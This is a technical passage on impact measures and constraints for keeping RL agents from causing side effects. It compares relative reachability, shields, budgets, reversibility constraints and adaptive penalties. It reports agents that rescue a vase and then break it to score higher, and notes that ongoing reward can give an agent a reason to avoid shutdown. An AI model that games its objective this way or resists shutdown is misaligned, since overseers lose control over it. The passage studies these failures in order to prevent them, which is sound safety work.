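Rare disasters are hard to penalize enough with relative reachability. The measure is an average between 0 and 1, so even an event that destroys every option adds at most $\beta$ to the penalty in one step. If the short route has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing such an event, the expected penalty is at most $\beta/10{,}000$. To outweigh the 4 units of reward the robot gains by taking that route, $\beta$ would have to exceed 40,000. With that weight, closing off 0.1% of all states would add a penalty of 40, and the robot could hardly do anything. A designer can penalize one disaster far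 more than everything else, but has to foresee it. A shield based on a safety game needs no such weight, because it treats every possible outcome as certain.

### When undoing a change is wrong

In the conveyor-belt test by Krakovna and colleagues, some agents rescued a vase and then put it back to break, which is called offsetting. Offsetting can earn an agent a higher score. The rescue earns 50 points in an episode of 20 steps. Suppose the agent lifts the vase after 4 steps and loses 1 point for each later step on which the world differs from the do-nothing baseline. If it keeps the vase safe, it loses 16 points and ends with 34. If it puts the vase back and the world matches the baseline again after 3 steps, it loses 3 points and ends with 47.

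With this baseline, undiscounted relative reachability avoided offsetting when it counted only losses in reachability, because it did not penalize the rescue. Versions that also counted gains produced offsetting.

A cost for breaking a vase creates no such incentive, because it isn't measured against a world in which the vase breaks anyway. If the budget for that cost is zero, the agent has to keep the vase off the belt.

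But people sometimes want an agent to reverse what it has done. An agent that opens the front door to go shopping, for example, should close it again before the wind knocks over a vase. Lindner and colleagues propose that the agent should undo effects that are only a means to the task, like the open door, but leave the task's consequences in place. The intact vase on the conveyor belt is one such consequence, and probably the reason somebody wanted the task done. If a causal graph of the environment is available, a program could identify the effects of reaching the goal and protect them from offsetting. Lindner and colleagues leave open how to do this for tasks without a distinct goal.

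In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues suggested the simpler solution of continuing to reward the agent for as long as the task remains done. If the agent in the example received 2 points for each step on which the vase is safe, it would no longer gain by breaking the vase. Lindner and colleagues object that this reward might also make the agent accept side effects of the finished state. An agent that is still rewarded after finishing also has a reason to avoid shutdown.

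With an always rule, the designer can directly require the clean-up they want, such as "whenever the door is open, close it within five steps". This rule doesn't apply to vases on conveyor belts, so it cannot cause offsetting there. But the designer must think of each thing the agent should put back.

### Why a budget gives no refunds

A budget has the opposite weakness, which is that the agent gets no credit for repairs. Costs are never negative, so nothing the agent does later can lower the total.

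Suppose the robot spills water, which has a cost of 1, and would lose 0.5 units of reward by stopping to wipe it up. Wiping the floor wouldn't reduce its total cost, so it drives on. If the designer had instead subtracted a penalty of 2 for a wet floor in the final state, the robot would clean up, because it would lose only 0.5 to avoid the penalty of 2.

Adding a cost for every minute the floor is wet helps somewhat, because cleaning up stops the cost from growing. A cost per minute gives the robot a reason to leave the corridor in the same way. But that reason disappears if the robot has plenty of budget left or the run is about to end.

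The designer could allow negative costs as refunds. *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines costs as non-negative, whereas the definition used by Anwar and colleagues permits any real number. Let $\Phi(s)$ be the amount of damage present in state $s$, and charge the agent for each increase in damage and refund it for each decrease. The total over a run is then

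$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big) = \Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

The intermediate terms cancel, leaving only the first and last states. The robot incurs a cost of 1 when it enters the corridor and is refunded 1 when it leaves, so its total cost is zero however long it stayed. Full refunds therefore turn a cumulative cost back into a final-state impact measure.

A partial refund avoids this. If the robot pays 1 each time it blocks the corridor and gets back a share $r$ each time it clears it, and the corridor starts out clear, the total is

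$$(1-r)\,N + r\,\Phi(s_T),$$

where $N$ is the number of blockages and $\Phi(s_T)$ is 1 if the corridor is still blocked at the end. With $r = 0.5$, a blockage that the robot clears costs 0.5 and one that it leaves behind costs 1. This combines a cumulative cost with a final-state measure, so the robot has a reason both to stay out and to clean up. However, a run that has exceeded its budget could now come back under it, so the limit is no longer a safety property, and a monitor cannot treat the first excess as final.

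### Adding the blockage to the state

Defenders of impact measures can reply that the corridor example only shows that the state description is poor. If the state includes a permanent flag for the blockage, undiscounted relative reachability does give a penalty of $\tfrac{1}{2}$, the same as for the broken fire door.

This enlarges the state, but constraints often need extra information too, so the larger state is not a fair objection. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (2021) adds the remaining budget and the remaining time to the state. An "always" rule needs the state of its automaton, which for the corridor is the same flag.

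An always rule requires this particular flag to stay off. Relative reachability only measures whether states have become unreachable, so it gives the same penalty for any permanent record. If the flag instead recorded that the robot had passed the nurses' station, passing the station would also incur a penalty of $\tfrac{1}{2}$.

With several flags, each flag's penalty also depends on the order in which they switch on. The first makes half of all states unreachable, the second makes half of the remaining states unreachable, and so on, so the penalties are $\tfrac{1}{2}$, $\tfrac{1}{4}$, $\tfrac{1}{8}, \ldots$ regardless of what the flags record.

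Suppose the state also records whether the robot has left its dock and whether it has passed the nurses' station, and both routes begin by doing these things. The long route then has a total penalty of $\tfrac{3}{4}$ and the short route has $\tfrac{7}{8}$. With weight $\beta$, they are worth

$$\text{long: } 6-\tfrac{3}{4}\beta, \qquad \text{short: } 10-\tfrac{7}{8}\beta, \qquad \text{staying in the dock: } 0.$$

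The robot prefers the long route to the short one only if $\beta$ exceeds 32, and to staying in its dock only if $\beta$ is below 8, so no value of $\beta$ makes it deliver the part by the long route.

The shrinking penalties bring back a mild form of what the Future of Life Institute calls the "what the hell effect", in which an agent that has taken one irreversible action has no reason to avoid others.

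Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps based on human feedback. This can solve the example. If the only states with any weight are those in which the robot has left the dock and passed the station but has never blocked the corridor, the two harmless flags incur no penalty and the blockage incurs the full penalty. But the designer has then specified which event is harmful, which is the same work as writing a cost function.

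Attainable utility preservation faces a similar choice. If its auxiliary rewards ignore the flag, it doesn't penalize the blockage, but random rewards over the enlarged states also change with harmless flags. A richer state can therefore let an impact measure detect temporary harm, but the measure then needs a list of which flags matter.

### Safety at first contact with the world

In a 2022 post written during the AI Safety Camp, a research programme, Schimpf and Fluri argue that impact measures offer too little protection when an agent first acts in the real world. Developers cannot fully prepare any agent for this, because every test environment leaves something out. Even a simple task can go badly wrong. For example, a robot fetching coffee might trample a child. The protection therefore has to work from the first action.

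Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation need a "warm-up" period, in which the agent explores to learn what it can reach or achieve. If this happens in a simulator, the results may not carry over to the real world. If it happens in the real world, the agent can do damage before the measure works.

The program used by Krakovna and colleagues initially treats different states as unreachable from one another and adds connections as the agent moves. So if the agent's first move changes the state, the penalty is the same whether the move breaks a fire door or only takes the agent one square to the left.

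Schimpf and Fluri offer arguments rather than experiments, and they acknowledge that attainable utility preservation has some theoretical guarantees. They also say that a method must work when the agent cannot observe everything, and that it must not prevent every large change, since some are beneficial.

Shields meet part of this challenge. The designer computes the safe set before the agent acts, so the agent is protected from its first step. But the computation requires a model, and models leave things out, just as test environments do. The shield whose designers had never seen the ramp wet would also fail the first time the agent encountered a wet ramp.

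Methods that explore without a complete model also depend on starting assumptions. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) begins with a set of states and actions known to be safe, and assumes that safety varies regularly enough for the agent to judge nearby states before visiting them. That assumption may fail if a steep drop lies next to safe ground.

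Shields have made progress on partial observability, which the method of Carr and colleagues handles when a suitable model exists. Shields are also better than impact measures at permitting large beneficial changes. An impact measure might discourage the robot from shutting off the hospital's water during a flood, but a rule about the corridor does not prevent it.

Schimpf and Fluri describe a case in which a disaster switches off the future-task reward altogether, in the version with a do-nothing reference agent. When outcomes are certain, the value of future task $i$ is

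$$V_i^*(s,s') = \min\big(V_i^*(s),\,V_i^*(s')\big),$$

where $s$ is the agent's state and $s'$ is the reference agent's state. In their example, a second, hostile AI destroys the world unless the first one intervenes. On a smaller scale, suppose a burst pipe will ruin a ward unless the robot closes a valve. The reference agent leaves the valve open, so $V_i^*(s')$ is zero for every task that needs the ward. The robot can save the ward and then smash its equipment without losing any of this reward. An always rule against smashing equipment would still apply, because it does not depend on what would have happened without the robot.

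### An impact penalty under a budget

Since the two approaches miss different harms, designers can combine them. The simplest way is to use an impact measure as the cost function and limit its total. This changes the trade-off between task reward and impact.

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) writes the usual objective as $U = u - \mu R$, where $u$ is the value of the task, $R$ is the impact and $\mu$ is its weight. A large enough gain in $u$ can outweigh any given impact, so the paper recommends capping $u$. With $\mu = 10$, for example, the robot does not break the fire door to take a short route worth 10, because $10 - 10 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 5$ is less than the 6 it earns on the long route. If the short route's reward rises to 12, the robot breaks the door.

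A budget of 0.4 on the impact of each run would stop the robot from breaking the door, however large the reward. The budget has to hold on every run, because a limit of 0.4 on the average impact would let the robot break the door on 80% of deliveries.

Lindner and colleagues point out that the weight of an impact penalty can be read as the Lagrange multiplier of an implied constraint. Designers often start with a high weight and lower it until the agent does something useful. The useful range may be narrow, and too large a step can take the agent straight from inaction to harm. For agents with spending limits, *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) sets a separate constraint for each budget on how often the agent overspends, because a penalty fixes one trade-off between success and spending but does not directly control that rate.

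Choosing a budget for impact is also difficult. An impact of 0.4 has no obvious meaning to a hospital manager. With $\gamma_r = 0.99$, ordinary movement can add up to 0.01 per step, so 40 harmless moves could use up a budget of 0.4. The combination also does not count the blocked corridor, because the impact measure gives the blockage no penalty.

### Requiring a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, turn reversibility into a constraint. They consider an agent that explores an unfamiliar environment and may receive an order to return at any time. A policy is $\delta$-safe if a return policy $\pi_r$ exists such that

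$$P\big(\text{the agent gets back to } s_0 \text{ from } S_T \text{ under } \pi_r\big) \ge \delta.$$

Here $s_0$ is the home state and $S_T$ is the state in which the order reaches the agent. The probability covers chance events and the agent's uncertainty about how the environment works. Suppose there are two possible ways home, each equally likely to be the only one that works. A way home certainly exists, but the agent doesn't know which one, so a fixed return policy has only a 50% chance of success.

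Deciding whether any $\delta$-safe policy exists is NP-hard. Moldovan and Abbeel solve a stricter problem in two steps:

1. For each state $s$, compute the best return policy and a lower bound $v(s)$ on its probability of success.
2. Solve a constrained Markov decision process that maximises exploration while keeping the discounted average of $v$, minus a correction for uncertainty, at $\delta$ or above.

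The second step uses the constraint to set a minimum on safety rather than a maximum on cost. The method could handle grids of up to 50 by 100 squares, and the experiments included Martian terrain. Its guarantee depends on the agent's prior beliefs, so it still needs assumptions when the agent first encounters an environment.

The constraint detects some lasting damage that nobody listed. If the fire door is intact in the home state, a robot that breaks it can never return to that state. But the constraint can permit damage late in a plan, because Moldovan and Abbeel assume that the order to return is equally likely at each step, given that it has not yet come. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the chance that it comes after 300 steps or more is only 4.9%. A policy that is certain to break the door at step 300 could therefore satisfy the constraint with $\delta = 0.95$. A fixed return time, which the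 method also permits, avoids this discounting of late damage.

Blocking a corridor passes the test at any $\delta$ if the robot can always drive out and return home. The constraint also doesn't account for the amount of damage. Once breaking one thing has made return impossible, breaking more things makes no difference to the constraint. A task that requires irreversible changes may have no permissible policy.

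### Ranking the task against its side effects

Instead of weighing reward against harm, a designer can rank them. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, put the task first and side effects second, with a slack $\delta$ for the task reward that the agent may give up. The agent first computes $Q_1(s,a)$, the value of each action for the task, and keeps only the actions that satisfy

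$$\max_{a'} Q_1(s,a') - Q_1(s,a) \le (1-\gamma)\,\delta.$$

It then chooses among these actions to minimise side effects. The factor $1-\gamma$ spreads the slack over the run, so that small losses at many steps don't add up to more than $\delta$.

Once the agent knows which actions have side effects, it can compute the smallest slack that avoids them all. It solves the task twice, once with every action available and once without the harmful ones, and takes the difference between the two values. In the corridor example, the slack is $10 - 6 = 4$. If the task is impossible without the harmful actions, the algorithm returns an infinite slack, and the user has to decide how much reward to give up.

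In one test problem, a car splashes pedestrians if it drives through puddles at high speed. Each move costs 1 at high speed and 2 at low speed. Ignoring discounting, a car that must cross three puddles therefore needs a slack of 3 to avoid splashing anyone. The agent uses its full slack even for a small reduction in harm, so a large slack can make it give up a lot of reward.

This ranking protects the task from excessive caution but is unsuitable when the harm is safety-critical. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) reverses the order. The agent has five separate objectives. Deference to people, a working off switch and truthfulness come before low impact, and the task comes last. The low-impact term is a version of attainable utility preservation that uses the agent's beliefs about the state.

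Large gaps between the weights enforce the order. If the task's value lies between $-B$ and $B$, and $|c_{\min}|$ is the smallest impact penalty that counts, the weights for low impact and for the task must satisfy

$$\alpha_4 > \frac{2B}{|c_{\min}|}\,\alpha_5.$$

With $B = 10$ and $|c_{\min}| = 0.1$, low impact must be weighted more than 200 times as heavily as the task. No task reward, however large, can then outweigh even the smallest impact that counts. But this weighting also rules out damage that a task requires if the agent has a less damaging option, such as not doing the task.

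Learning to follow a ranking of objectives is harder than learning a single reward. Tercan and Prabhu (*Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, 2024) note that several earlier methods were heuristics without guarantees and could fail to reach the goal. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, 2022) prove that their algorithms converge to policies that respect the ranking, and use them to impose safety constraints.

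Rankings can also include an impact measure directly. *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety* treats impact as a separate objective and compares ways of combining it with the task objective.

### Adjusting the penalty while the agent works

Instead of fixing the weight of an impact penalty in advance, Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust it after each action. Their penalty resembles attainable utility preservation, but compares scores from several overseers, which can be smaller language models. After action $t$, the weight changes by

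$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\ell_t - \alpha),$$

where $\ell_t$ is the observed loss from violations, $\alpha$ is the target rate and $\eta$ is a step size. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.1$, a violation with a loss of 1 raises the weight by 0.09, and each clean action lowers it by 0.01. Nine clean actions thus cancel out one violation, and the weight stays level when one action in ten is a violation. The rule has the same form as the multiplier update in primal-dual training, but it operates while the agent is in use.

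Overman and Bayati tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text-based games with labels for unethical actions such as deception and theft. A violation counted only if the agent could have chosen a less harmful action. The table shows results from one game, with ten runs of 100 steps per setting:

| Setting | Violation rate | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the least harmful action | 0.0% | 35.0 |
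| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

At a target of 15%, the agent earned about as much as it did without a penalty and committed about 40% fewer violations. It slightly missed the strictest target, which Overman and Bayati attribute to the short runs.

With this method, the designer doesn't have to choose a weight, but someone or something must recognise each violation after it happens. Its guarantee applies to the long-run average loss, so it has the same weakness as an average budget. Ten violations in a row followed by 90 clean actions would meet a target of 10%. Overman and Bayati consider the method less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes and recommend monitoring individual actions separately for those.
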